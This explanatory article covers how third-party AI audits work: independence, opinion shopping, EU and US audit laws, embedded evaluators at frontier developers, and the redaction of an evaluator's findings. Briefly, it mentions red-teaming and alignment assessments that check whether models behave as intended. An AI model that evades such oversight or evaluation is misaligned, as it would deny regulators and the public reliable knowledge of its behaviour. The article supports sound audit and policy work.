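# How third-party audits of AI systems work in practice: independence, evidence, remediation and accountability

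## What a third-party AI audit is, who takes part, and where the law requires one

In a third-party AI audit, an outside body (the auditor) examines an AI system, or the company behind it, against stated requirements (the audit criteria) and reports a conclusion that other people can rely on. The company or agency being examined is the auditee. Most people with an interest in the result, such as regulators, customers or the users of a platform, cannot inspect the system themselves, so they rely on the audit instead.

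Third-party AI audits are based on financial audits, in which an accounting firm checks a company's books and signs an opinion on them. Lawmakers began to require AI audits in the early 2020s, first for hiring software in New York City and then for the largest online platforms in the European Union. By late 2026, much of their attention had moved to frontier developers, the few companies that build the most capable general-purpose models. Illinois will require yearly audits of the largest frontier developers from 2028, and six technology companies have told the White House that they will hire external auditors by 31 December 2026.

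### What counts as an audit

Many people use "assess", "evaluate", "audit" and "verify" interchangeably, and the Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) uses "third-party assessment" as an umbrella term for outside parties doing any of these to AI systems. *Who Audits the Auditors?* (2022), a survey of people who do this work, defines an auditor more narrowly, as someone who judges a system against specific criteria and gives findings and recommendations to the auditee, the public, or another party such as a regulator or a court.

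An evaluation measures what a system does or can do, and it needs no such criteria. For example, a team might measure how often a chatbot gives working instructions for a dangerous procedure. That rate becomes evidence in an audit if a law or the company's own published policy sets a maximum and the team reports whether the chatbot stayed under it.

In red-teaming, people or other AI models attack a system to make it misbehave. A successful attack proves that a weakness exists, but a red team that finds nothing has not shown that the system complies with any requirement. A certificate is a certifying body's statement that a system or organisation met a standard. It usually lasts for a fixed term and is normally based on an audit. An impact assessment mostly forecasts whom a system might harm and how, and is often written by the organisation planning to use the system. *Who Audits the Auditors?*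 acknowledges that some people in the field think impact assessments or red teams would do more for accountability than audits do, so disagreement about the boundaries between these methods is partly disagreement about what works.

American legislation has added another name for a third-party auditor, the independent verification organisation (IVO). Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, describe an IVO as a licensed, independent, expert-led body that assesses whether an AI system meets specific criteria for safety, risk and trustworthiness. They also want each finding to apply to a particular version of a system in a particular use, and never to a developer or a product brand in general. For example, one model may both screen job applicants and draft emails, and perhaps only the screening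 needs an outside check.

### First, second and third parties

A company's own staff carry out a first-party audit, and a contractor or business partner carries out a second-party audit. Third-party audits are harder to define because two definitions are in use, and they classify real cases differently.

*Who Audits the Auditors?* uses a strict definition, under which a third-party auditor has no contract with the auditee. Almost no legally required audit meets this definition, since the auditee usually hires the auditor. (The paper itself refers to New York City's rule as requiring "third-party audits", although employers and software vendors hire the auditors there.) Statutes use a looser definition, under which a third-party auditor has no stake in the auditee beyond the audit. The auditee may pay for the audit, but whether an auditor can stay independent of a paying client is a separate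 and difficult question. The looser definition is more useful for legal audits because the strict one would exclude the whole European system.

Two audits of hiring software show why the label "third-party audit" can be disputed. Christo Wilson and Alan Mislove, researchers working as contractors for the candidate-screening company pymetrics, examined its code and tested its performance on deliberately biased data. Pymetrics then marketed the result as a third-party audit. Other researchers objected in an open letter because the company had funded the study and several of its employees were co-authors. The objection holds under both definitions, because even if the funding were acceptable, an auditee's staff cannot co-write an independent conclusion about their employer. The consultancy ORCAA reviewed documents and interviewed stakeholders for HireVue, a competitor of pymetrics. Critics accused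 HireVue of misrepresenting the results and putting the report behind a non-disclosure agreement. ORCAA may well have had no stake beyond its fee, but outsiders could not freely read and use its conclusion, as an audit is meant to allow.

### Three cases at the edges

When a large platform hires an accounting firm to check its compliance with EU law, the firm uses articles of the statute as its criteria and gives an opinion on each, and the platform has to publish the report. This is plainly an audit, and it counts as third-party under the law, though it is second-party under the strict definition. It may involve less direct testing of AI than readers would expect from the term "AI audit", because many of the legal duties concern how the company assesses risks and handles content, and much of the evidence is therefore about its procedures.

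An evaluator who tests an unreleased model at the developer's invitation works close to the technology, but often nobody has set a requirement for the model to meet. According to Kalkar and colleagues, these evaluations happen when a frontier company opts in or pays for them, and the company largely controls what the evaluator examines and what becomes public. In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI committed to embedding independent evaluators inside their companies with "employee-like" privileges. That access should improve the evaluations, but an audit also needs criteria and a conclusion that reaches somebody outside the company. An evaluation would come much closer to an audit if the evaluator judged whether the developer had followed its own published safety policy and reported the answer.

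Journalists sometimes audit a system by collecting its outputs without asking anyone. In the best-known uninvited audit, the investigative newsroom ProPublica analyzed a score that the company Northpointe sold for predicting whether defendants would reoffend. ProPublica found that the score wrongly flagged Black defendants as likely reoffenders more often than white defendants. The analysis counts as a third-party audit even in the strict sense, because the reporters chose a criterion, equal false-alarm rates, and published a conclusion meant to hold the company to account. This kind of audit has no legal standing, though, and it can be risky. *Who Audits the Auditors?* reports one journalist's view that the biggest barrier was probably the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the American anti-hacking law, because automated data collection often breaks a website's terms of service. The journalist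 still regarded the law as a threat even though a federal court had held in *Sandvig v. Barr* that research into algorithmic discrimination does not violate it.

Uninvited auditors can show that a system does harm if they have enough of its outputs. They can hardly clear the company, though, because they cannot see its internal controls or the uses they did not sample.

### One audit from start to finish

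The Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, has the most detailed audit procedure. An audit involves an auditor and an auditee, which the Act calls the provider. It may also involve a regulator that enforces the underlying rules, which under the Act is mainly the European Commission, the EU's executive. Some regimes also have an oversight body that admits auditors and can discipline them. Researchers, advertisers and campaign groups may use the report. Audits are done for the sake of the people affected by the system, but the official outline assigns no step to them.

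The provider selects an auditor and pays for the audit. EUR-Lex's *Digital Services Act*, the official summary of the audit rules, states that the auditor must meet requirements on independence, expertise and ethics, and that each subcontractor must meet the legal requirements individually. The provider and auditor then sign an agreement on scope, responsibilities and timeline. They attach it to the final report and note any later changes, so readers can compare what the auditor planned to examine with what it examined.

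Before testing begins, the provider sends the auditor information on its internal controls, risk analysis and IT systems. During testing, the provider must give the auditor full access to data, personnel and systems, and help it analyse what it receives. The auditor must estimate the risk of reaching a wrong conclusion and choose methods that reduce that risk. The standard is "reasonable" assurance, which in auditing means high confidence but not certainty.

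Auditors commonly show the auditee a draft so that its staff can correct factual mistakes or produce a missing document. This also gives the auditee an obvious chance to press for softer wording. The auditor then issues a conclusion for each obligation, which is positive, positive with comments, or negative, and an overall opinion on compliance with the Act. Where the result is negative, the auditor adds advice on how to improve.

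According to EUR-Lex, the provider publishes the report three months after the audit's completion. It also responds to the recommendations in an implementation report, which sets out the steps it has taken or is taking, and shares both documents with the Commission and other regulators. The Commission can use the results when it supervises the platform. EUR-Lex's outline includes no separate retest. Follow-up comes mainly from the next annual audit, which covers the period since the last one and ought to find any failure the provider did not correct. Kalkar and colleagues would go further for IVOs. They want the auditor to retest corrected systems and check that the corrections broke nothing else, and they want unresolved disputes to stay visible in the record.

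### What auditors said in 2022

Few of these steps were standard when *Who Audits the Auditors?* mapped the field. The study identified 438 individuals and 189 organisations with some part in AI auditing, and drew on interviews with ten leading figures and 152 survey responses. Only 7% of auditors used a standardised framework and set of tools. The researchers asked 43 auditors for a link to their audit process. Seven supplied any documentation, four supplied results, and several cited client confidentiality as a reason for not sharing. Most auditors (80%) had recommended changes that the auditee never made, and 65% had no commitment from auditees to fix problems within a set time.

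Ninety-five per cent of respondents wanted the law to require audits, 82% wanted mandatory disclosure of results, and 86% held both the vendor of a system and the client using it responsible for harm. They were more divided on how far the audit and disclosure requirements should go. Of all respondents, 53% wanted audits required only for high-stakes systems, while 42% wanted them required for every AI system. Similarly, 42% wanted full publication of code, methods and outcomes, while 39% preferred key metrics only.

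They split almost evenly on whether the law should define an audit. Liz O'Sullivan, who ran the auditing firm Parity, feared that requiring "audits" without defining them would attract disingenuous businesses to supply them. Cathy O'Neil, the head of ORCAA, worried that legal definitions would be too narrow. Both dangers are real, and guarding against one makes the other somewhat worse.

Only 56 respondents had taken part in an audit, and only 11 identified themselves as third-party auditors, so the paper's finding that half of third-party auditors lacked access to data or technical details they needed describes a handful of people. Ninety respondents were in the United States. The broad support for mandatory audits also came from a group in which many would gain work or influence from them. The complaints about ignored recommendations seem more reliable, since auditors were describing their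 own experience and had little reason to publicize it.

### Where the law requires an audit

Formal accreditation of auditors was among the respondents' lowest priorities in 2022. Several American states have since made the licensing or registration of auditors a central part of their plans, and some have done so without requiring any company to undergo an audit. The main regimes as of early December 2026 are these:

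| Regime | Who must undergo an audit | How often | From when | Binding? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Digital Services Act, Article 37 | Platforms and search engines with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU | At least yearly | Duty starts four months after designation; first audit due within a year of that date | Yes |
| New York City Local Law 144 | Automated tools that employers and employment agencies use in hiring and promotion | Within the year before use | 2023 | Yes |
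| Illinois SB 315 | Frontier developers with revenue above $500 million in the preceding year | Yearly | 1 January 2028 | Yes |
| California SB 813 | Nobody; the state will designate IVOs | No audit duty | State agency must act by 1 January 2028 | On the agency only |
| California AB 1405 | Nobody; auditors must register | No audit duty | 1 January 2029 | On auditors |
| Connecticut HB 5222 | Nobody; companies may volunteer for a pilot | No set interval | Enacted May 2026 | No |
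| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI | Signatories' models that pose systemic risk (external evaluation) | By model, with exceptions | August 2025 | Voluntary code under a binding law |
| White House accord | Six signatory companies | No set interval | Auditor hired by 31 December 2026 | No |

Illinois is the first state to mandate independent audits of frontier AI developers, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, and the audit requirement follows a year later. Only the state's attorney general can enforce the law, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). Those sums are small for a company above the revenue threshold, at most 0.6% of a year's revenue per violation.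 LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026) shows that the law also has rules on auditors' access and on reporting, retaining and publishing the results. The choice of auditor is fairly open. Kalkar and colleagues found no authority that designates auditors, only a requirement that they be "competent" and "financially independent" of the companies.

California has started by regulating the auditors. Under SB 813, the state's Government Operations Agency will convene working groups on standards and designate organisations with proven expertise in assessing AI risks, which must report yearly to the agency and the legislature, according to CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026). A companion law, AB 1405, creates a public registry of auditors. From 2029, only registered auditors may offer, sell or conduct the audits it covers, and anyone may report them for misconduct, according to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). Illinois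 will therefore create demand for auditors before California has finished deciding who qualifies. Virginia is at an earlier stage, with a 2026 law that orders a study of IVO licensing. *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*, from the Transparency Coalition, an advocacy group that supports such laws, anticipates a licensing bill there in early 2027.

Connecticut can approve up to five independent verification organizations (IVOs) to assess AI systems against state-set risk standards. A company that passes can obtain what Kalkar and colleagues quote as "evidentiary support" in civil cases. This gives companies that expect lawsuits a reason to volunteer for assessment, but just as much reason to look for the most lenient IVO.

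Developers can sign the European code of practice for general-purpose AI to help show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Signatories whose models pose systemic risk, meaning risk of harm on a very large scale, agree to bring in independent external evaluators, unless a model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the company cannot find qualified evaluators. This counts as evaluation under the definitions above, because the evaluators measure what the model can do and how well its safeguards hold, but don't assess whether the developer complies with the law.

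The White House accord, which President Trump and leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed on 29 September 2026, is the newest and least detailed of these arrangements. Trump called it "morally binding". The text is under 400 words long, according to AFP's *What's in Trump's AI deal and who has reacted?* (2026). *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that the signatories promise "robust internal controls", an "independent external auditor" to assess whether those controls work, and a committee of each company's board to consider the auditors' reports. The accord therefore names the audited company's own board as the reader of the audit.

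On 3 December, after meeting the administration's AI task force, the companies agreed to hire an external auditor "to monitor model safety" by the end of the month, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Minimum internal standards for the controls are not due until 31 January 2027, so an auditor may start work a month before there are definite standards to audit against. Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that the auditors also have no deadline for finishing.

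The accord leaves room for later legislation. Congress has two relevant texts, but neither was law by early December 2026. One is the discussion draft in the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026). The other is the FRONTIER AI Act, which as introduced in July would require very large frontier developers to undergo an IVO assessment every six months.

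## Auditor independence: selection, payment and freedom to publish

The White House accord commits six companies to an "independent external auditor" but does not define independence. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out that it also has no rules on who may do the work or on conflicts of interest, so two developers could keep the same promise with assessments of very different quality. Desai runs Schellman, which sells accredited AI assurance and would probably gain from stricter entry rules. But the omission is easy to confirm and would not have been hard to fix. New York City's rules on hiring software, for example, disqualify an auditor who helped to use, develop or distribute the tool, who works for the employer or vendor during the audit, or who has a material financial interest in either.

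New York's definition lets an auditor count as independent even though the employer or vendor picks and pays it. Independence depends on who selects the auditor, who pays, what other business or social ties the two sides have, and who decides what the auditor may publish. An arrangement can be sound on one of these and weak on another. In Britain, the Financial Conduct Authority can order a review of a financial firm by an outside expert, known as a "skilled person". Kalkar and colleagues note that the firm pays for the review even when the authority appoints the reviewer. An evaluator who takes no money from a company may still need its permission to publish.

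### How "the auditee pays" leads to opinion shopping

Opinion shopping means choosing or replacing an auditor to get a more favourable conclusion. It can happen without a bribe or any discussion of the result.

Suppose a platform must undergo an audit every year and has patchy records on one legal duty. It asks several firms for proposals. From their past reports and the scope they propose, it can guess which of them will be strict, and it signs with one that seems reasonable. The auditor then faces questions with no clear answer, such as whether a thin risk assessment breaks the law. The partner in charge knows that the firm could lose next year's contract, and perhaps some consulting work too, if the answer is harsh, while a generous answer is unlikely to hurt the firm soon. If the auditor reports a failure anyway, the platform can hire someone else next year, and other auditors will notice.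 After a few rounds, the lenient firms have most of the clients, even if every auditor sincerely believes in their own judgments.

Credit rating agencies had a similar problem before the 2008 financial crisis. Banks paid the agencies to rate their securities, and Kalkar and colleagues recount that a bank that did not get the top rating from one agency would go to another that would give it. Investors relied on the ratings, which no longer reflected the risk of the underlying mortgages. The same process should be slower in AI auditing, because a bank could shop around for each new security, while a platform audited yearly can do so only once a year. But outsiders may never find out that an audit of a platform's risk assessment was too lenient, whereas the banks' securities eventually defaulted in public.

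### The pollution auditors of Gujarat

The best evidence that these incentives matter comes from pollution control. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, ran a two-year randomised experiment with the environmental regulator of Gujarat, an industrial state in western India. Plants there already had to hire a private auditor each year to measure their pollution and report to the regulator. The economists took 473 plants, left about half of them in the existing system, and moved the others, picked at random, to a new one with four changes:

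- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central pool paid the auditor a flat fee, high enough to cover proper measurements and a modest profit.
- Independent technical staff revisited a random sample of plants and measured the same pollutants again. The paper calls these visits back-checks.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were close to the back-checks.

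The existing system was largely corrupt. Auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, when the true figure was 59%, and a suspicious number of their readings fell just under the limit. Auditors in the new system were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant complied. Some auditors worked in both systems at once and were more truthful in the new one, so the improvement came from the terms of the work and not from hiring more honest people. Plants in the new system then cut their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, about a fifth of the typical spread between plants, and the worst polluters cut the most.

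Because the first three changes took effect together, nobody can tell from the experiment how much random assignment would have achieved alone. This limits the experiment's usefulness for AI policy, where most proposals adopt only one or two of the changes.

The result on auditors' incentives should carry over to AI audits, because auditors in Gujarat worked under the same basic terms as auditors under the Digital Services Act: the auditee chose them, paid them and could replace them the next year. There is no obvious reason why accountants auditing under the Act would be immune to the incentive that distorted engineers' readings in Gujarat, although large firms have a reputation to protect, which may restrain them somewhat.

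The back-checks are harder to copy in AI audits. A second engineer can put a probe in the same chimney and compare the readings. Some AI audit evidence can be checked in the same way, for example by recalculating a bias ratio from the same hiring data or repeating an attack on the same version of a model. But auditors under the Digital Services Act also judge whether a platform's measures against risks to civic debate are reasonable and effective, and two honest auditors could disagree about that. If their pay depended on matching a back-checker's opinion, they would mostly learn to guess that opinion.

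Gujarat also had hundreds of plants and plenty of auditors. Very few organisations can evaluate a frontier model, so a random draw would often select an unqualified auditor or the same two or three organisations. The plants in Gujarat also had a reason to care about truthful reports, because the reports went to a regulator that could punish them. An honest auditor who reports only to the developer's board, as the accord provides, would not create the same pressure.

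### X replaces its auditor

The clearest suspected case of opinion shopping in AI auditing so far involves the social network X. Under the Digital Services Act, the largest platforms must assess systemic risks to matters such as public health, fundamental rights and civic debate (Article 34) and reduce those risks (Article 35). Albert's *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* reviews all 19 audit reports from the first round, in 2024. Three of the "Big Four" accounting firms (EY, Deloitte and KPMG) wrote 17 of them. Most auditors gave positive conclusions on the risk duties, sometimes adding comments to request clearer policies or better paperwork.

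X's auditor, FTI Consulting, is outside that group and was the only auditor to give negative conclusions on these duties. FTI found that X had not properly examined how its recommendation system, content moderation, advertising and use of data affected systemic risks. X told FTI that it had a separate assessment of its data risks but failed to produce it. FTI also criticised X's policy of "Freedom of Speech, Not Reach", under which X leaves more borderline posts up but shows them to fewer people. X counted the policy only as a way of reducing risk, while FTI expected it to consider that leaving the posts up might also create risk. On the duty to preserve supporting documents, which other platforms passed easily, FTI reached no conclusion because it could not verify that X had kept the documents or even created them.

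The European Commission had been investigating X since December 2023, partly over the same risk duties. The European Contact Group, an industry coalition that includes EY, Deloitte, KPMG and BDO, advises auditors to withhold conclusions in many such cases because the Commission may hold evidence they have not seen. FTI did not follow that advice.

X refused to carry out FTI's recommendations on the risk duties. In its published response, it cited the ongoing investigation, the uncertain meaning of the law, and the chance that FTI's findings would conflict with the Commission's eventual decision. It then hired BDO, which followed the coalition's guidance in the second round and gave no conclusion on the duties under investigation. The second-round reports, published in late November 2025, therefore contained no new audit judgment on the failures FTI had described.

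Albert sees the switch as a sign that platforms can replace an inconvenient auditor with a more deferential one. The order of events supports that reading, since BDO's silence was predictable from its membership of the coalition. X's change was also unusual, because seventeen of the nineteen platforms kept their auditors.

X's change of auditor from FTI to BDO may have an innocent explanation, though. The Digital Services Act does not require a platform to keep its auditor, and it bars a firm from auditing the same platform for more than ten years in a row. Other EU rules normally require banks and listed companies to replace their financial auditor after ten years, so that the auditor and client don't grow too close. AliExpress also changed auditors after the first round, although it had received no negative conclusion on the risk duties. X may have believed that FTI had misread an untested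 law, and the Commission may yet interpret parts of it differently from FTI. FTI may also have had its own reasons to leave. BDO treated X as other auditors had already treated AliExpress, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok.

Public evidence does not establish what X intended, but rotation is a weak explanation because X changed auditors after one year, not ten. Legal uncertainty is a better reason to dispute a finding than to ignore all the advice that came with it. Whatever the motive, the case exposes a weakness in the law. If auditors served fixed terms of, say, four years, a platform could not dismiss a critical auditor early or keep a friendly one indefinitely, and nobody would have to guess why it changed auditors.

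### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

Unlike platforms, frontier developers do not have to hire an auditor. They have so far invited evaluators of their own choosing, and since September 2026 some of these have begun working inside the companies. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), such "embedded" evaluators can watch a model develop during training, follow release decisions and talk directly to staff. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, compared them to the government supervisors who work inside some banks. Sam Altman, OpenAI's head, also welcomed the idea. The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic open their doors, watchdogs want full access* (2026) reports that outside experts responded with a letter of conditions, which the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton backed.

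The comparison with banks leaves out that a bank cannot choose or dismiss its supervisor. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, objects that Anthropic can revoke at will any authority over it held by METR, the nonprofit evaluator Amodei had named as an example. This is correct as long as no law backs the arrangement, and it would be true of any other evaluator in METR's place. Anthropic's public promise does offer some protection, because withdrawing access would embarrass the company, but only while people are paying attention.

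Anthropic's first embedded evaluator was the consultancy Accenture, whose AI business, Faculty, leads the work. The work covers red-teaming, tests of the safeguards, and "alignment assessments", which examine whether a model behaves as its developers intend. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, reports that Anthropic will fund the work directly, but acknowledged in the same announcement that pooled or government funding, neither of which exists yet, would be better.

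Anthropic later published its own criteria for independence. In Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), the company states that evaluators should hold no equity in the developer they evaluate and should not depend on it financially or operationally. Accenture probably passes the financial test. Even if Anthropic's entire billion went to Accenture as fees, it would come to about $200 million a year, or roughly 0.3% of Accenture's yearly revenue of around $70 billion. (The share would be far larger for Faculty alone, whose managers will presumably be the ones negotiating with Anthropic.)

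Accenture's commercial tie to Anthropic is more awkward. According to Stanciuc, Accenture is the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, and also earns money by helping other businesses adopt AI. A large customer has good reason to find out about a product's defects, but less reason to publish them when its own staff rely on the product and its clients may be about to buy it.

METR has no consulting business like Accenture's, but it has disclosed that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre, Constellation, which also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that financial audit rules would probably force METR to step aside, since an accountant who had lived with or dated people at the client would normally have a conflict of interest. The pool of qualified evaluators is also small and overlaps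 heavily with the staff of frontier companies, so Kalkar and colleagues worry that both groups may share the same ideas about which risks matter and overlook the same things.

*Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that some evaluators have also been attacked for close ties to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that has long warned about catastrophic risks from AI. A shared fear of catastrophe could make an evaluator too severe, even if friendships with company staff encourage leniency, and it is hard to say which effect would be stronger. Neither these critics nor those who object to the friendships have pointed to a published METR finding that was wrong because of such bias. Most people who understand frontier models learned about them in or near the companies that build them, so a rule against every social tie would exclude many of the evaluators best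 able to notice when a company is fooling itself.

### Who controls publication

Amodei promised in September that outside evaluators could publish their key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI promised "editorial independence" a few days later. But two people familiar with the talks told Reuters anonymously that Anthropic and OpenAI had privately sought significant control over what evaluators could publish (*Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, 2026). According to Stan's summary of the Reuters account, *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* (2026), the companies wanted strict control until at least 5 October, and Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have moved on by 8 October.

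Both companies disputed parts of this. Anthropic said that evaluators it already knows choose their own methods and decide what to publish, but that it reserves the right to review and approve reports from new firms while they learn how its models work. OpenAI said that it does not want to approve whole reports, that it usually removes confidential details, and that evaluators may disclose that it made large cuts.

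Developers have serious reasons for wanting some control over what evaluators publish. Anthropic argues that some safety information would help malicious actors, and that other details, such as how much computing power it uses and how it trains its models, are commercially sensitive. An evaluator with an employee's access will learn many things that have nothing to do with safety but would be useful to a competitor. A report that describes a working attack on a model is dangerous if it appears before the company has fixed the weakness, which is why security researchers usually give a software maker some weeks or months before they publish. A new evaluator can also misunderstand a complicated system and publish an error that is hard to take back.

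These reasons justify removing some facts and delaying others, but they don't really justify a right to approve the whole report. If Anthropic is worried that new firms will make mistakes, it could send them corrections and let them decide what to change, which is how auditors commonly handle a draft. A right of approval also gives the company power over findings that are accurate but unwelcome. The companies have an obvious interest in how their models look because, according to Reuters, they are seeking trillion-dollar valuations in possible stock market listings.

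Two proposed safeguards against leaks would create new problems. One would have company employees observe the embedded teams, but staff may speak less freely to an evaluator when a colleague is present. The other would stop evaluators embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. This seems reasonable for individuals, but if it applied to whole organisations, each would depend on a single developer for most of its frontier work and have much more to lose by offending it.

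Anthropic announced on 15 October that METR's team had started work. According to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026), six METR evaluators received access similar to an employee's, and Anthropic cannot veto their conclusions. The company can still require redactions of certain sensitive findings, as EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports.

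Three weeks later, METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examined how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research and showed how a redaction differs from a veto. METR writes that it could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, describing the cuts as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers." METR had negotiated the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and to say whether its own findings depended on the missing material. It also listed which important evidence it could and could not discuss.

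This was much better than a silent edit, because readers at least know what kind of evidence is missing. But they still cannot check the reasoning, which is a serious loss because METR also reports that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Readers have to trust METR's judgment, so its social ties to the company matter more than they would if the evidence were public. Anthropic's explanation is also plausible. Details of how a leading company uses AI to speed up its research are probably among its most valuable secrets, but outsiders would need those same details to judge the risk.

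*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) suggests limiting the damage from redaction by publishing a summary or redacted version and giving the full report to the company's board, its executives and in some cases a regulator. A regulator or board that reads both versions can tell whether the company cut secrets or criticism, but the board has less reason to complain.

### Comparing the remedies

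Most remedies repair one or two parts of independence and leave the others alone. The arrangements below differ mainly in who chooses the auditor and where the money comes from:

| Arrangement | Who chooses the auditor | Where the money comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Digital Services Act audit | The platform | The platform |
| Accenture at Anthropic | Anthropic | Anthropic, with investment by Accenture |
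| British skilled-person review | The regulator or the firm | The firm |
| Gujarat's experimental system | A random draw | A central pool |
| Fund that Kalkar and colleagues propose | An independent administrator | Compulsory fees on companies |

Having a regulator assign auditors is the most direct way to prevent opinion shopping, and the British reviews show that the audits themselves need no public money. But the regulator must be independent too. In November 2026 PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that officials at the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, an independent division of the US Commerce Department, had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. If a body in that position assigned auditors, a developer might expect the strictness of its auditor to depend on whether it was in political favour.

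With a pooled fund, companies would no longer choose their auditors or pay them directly. Kalkar and colleagues propose a version in which the law requires companies to pay fees into a fund, and a separately governed administrator invites bids for each evaluation. Each bidder submits a plan, and the administrator compares prices only among bidders with adequate expertise, security and staffing. The company may object that an evaluator has a documented conflict or lacks a qualification, but it cannot pick one itself. The evaluator is paid at agreed milestones, such as delivering the evidence, and earns nothing extra for a favourable report or for finding more failures. Part of the fund is reserved for repeat evaluations, which neither the companies nor the original evaluator can block. This reserve could pay for checks similar to Gujarat's back-checks.

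This plan depends on the fee being compulsory. Public companies in the United States must pay fees to support the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which oversees their auditors, and they face legal action if they refuse. Voluntary funding is less secure. Meta funds its Oversight Board, which hears appeals against Meta's content decisions, through a trust that began with $130 million over six years. The trust is irrevocable, but Kalkar and colleagues observe that the Board still relies on Meta to top it up. Nobody has yet set up a compulsory fund for AI audits, and even a good one would not settle who controls publication.

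A revenue cap limits how much of an auditor's income may come from one client. Under EU rules on financial audits, an auditor that earns more than 15% of its income from one bank or listed company for three years in a row must raise the matter with the client's audit committee. There are too few frontier developers for this threshold to work well. An evaluator that earned all its income in equal shares from the six signatories of the accord would get about 17% from each and exceed the threshold, while Accenture would easily stay below it. A strict cap would therefore favour large consultancies, which tend to have the most other business with AI companies, over specialists that do little except evaluate models.

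It makes more sense to restrict the other services that auditors sell to the companies they audit. Kalkar and colleagues want to bar verification organisations from selling advice or repairs to the companies they evaluate, much as the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 bars American financial auditors from selling certain other services to their audit clients. The Digital Services Act has a narrower rule. It bars auditors from selling a platform other services related to the audited matters in the twelve months before or after the audit.

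Brundage and colleagues recommend cooling-off periods for individuals, so that a company's former employees could not immediately audit it and its auditors could not immediately take jobs there. The second restriction seems more urgent, because an evaluator who hopes to join the company has a reason to be lenient. Both would shrink an already small workforce. The same paper calls for compulsory disclosure of financial relationships and for standard terms of engagement to prevent companies from shopping for auditors. Many of its contributors work at organisations that evaluate or audit AI, including METR and Apollo Research, so these restrictions would apply to them.

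Disclosure is the easiest remedy, and evaluators can begin without waiting for a law, as METR did when it disclosed its social ties. Disclosure helps readers decide how much to trust a report, but it doesn't change the auditor's incentives.

The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of evaluation organisations, published AEF-1 in 2025, a voluntary standard that sets minimum operating conditions for independent third-party evaluations. According to Kalkar and colleagues, it bars people from evaluating a company in which they or an immediate family member directly hold equity. This rule is clear and easy to check, and it addresses a real temptation at companies whose shares may soon be worth a great deal. It does not cover a close friend's shares, a shared office or a large consulting contract. The six signatories could write the rule into the contracts they are due to sign by 31 December and add a requirement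 to publish any other ties.

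## Audit criteria: what the system is measured against, and who decides

An independent auditor can still produce an uninformative report if the criteria are weak. A pass means only that the system met the requirements the auditor checked, so readers need to know what those requirements were and who wrote them. For example, an auditor could truthfully report that a chatbot follows its maker's policy on medical advice even if the policy requires only a disclaimer at the end of each answer.

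The criteria for AI audits come from laws, standards bodies and the auditees themselves. A law can prescribe a numerical test, as New York City does for hiring software, or impose an open-ended duty, such as handling users' complaints in a "timely" way. A standards body can publish a technical standard, and an auditee can write its own policy and have the auditor check whether it complied. In practice, audits combine these sources, because a company's own policy tends to fill the gaps a law or standard leaves.

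### New York City's test for hiring software

New York City's Local Law 144 bars employers and employment agencies from using an "automated employment decision tool" unless an independent auditor has done a "bias audit" of it within the past year. The city enacted the law in 2021 and began enforcing it in July 2023. It covers jobs based at least part-time in an office in the city, remote jobs attached to such an office, and employment agencies located in the city.

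A tool falls under the law if it uses machine learning or a similar technique to produce a simplified output, such as a score or a ranking, and the employer relies on that output alone, weighs it more heavily than any other criterion, or lets it overrule other conclusions. Employers must post a summary of the audit on their website and notify candidates ten business days before using the tool. Fines run from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day.

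The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) sets out the calculation. The auditor first finds each group's selection rate, the share of its applicants whom the tool moves forward, and then computes the impact ratio:

impact ratio = the group's selection rate ÷ the highest group's selection rate

Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply, and the tool advances 40 of the men and 25 of the women. The selection rates are 0.40 and 0.25, so the women's impact ratio is 0.25 ÷ 0.40 = 0.625. Under a rule of thumb called the four-fifths rule, American regulators treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of possible discrimination. The tool would have had to advance 32 women to reach 0.8. The auditor repeats the calculation by sex, by race and ethnicity, and by combinations of the two, such as Black women.

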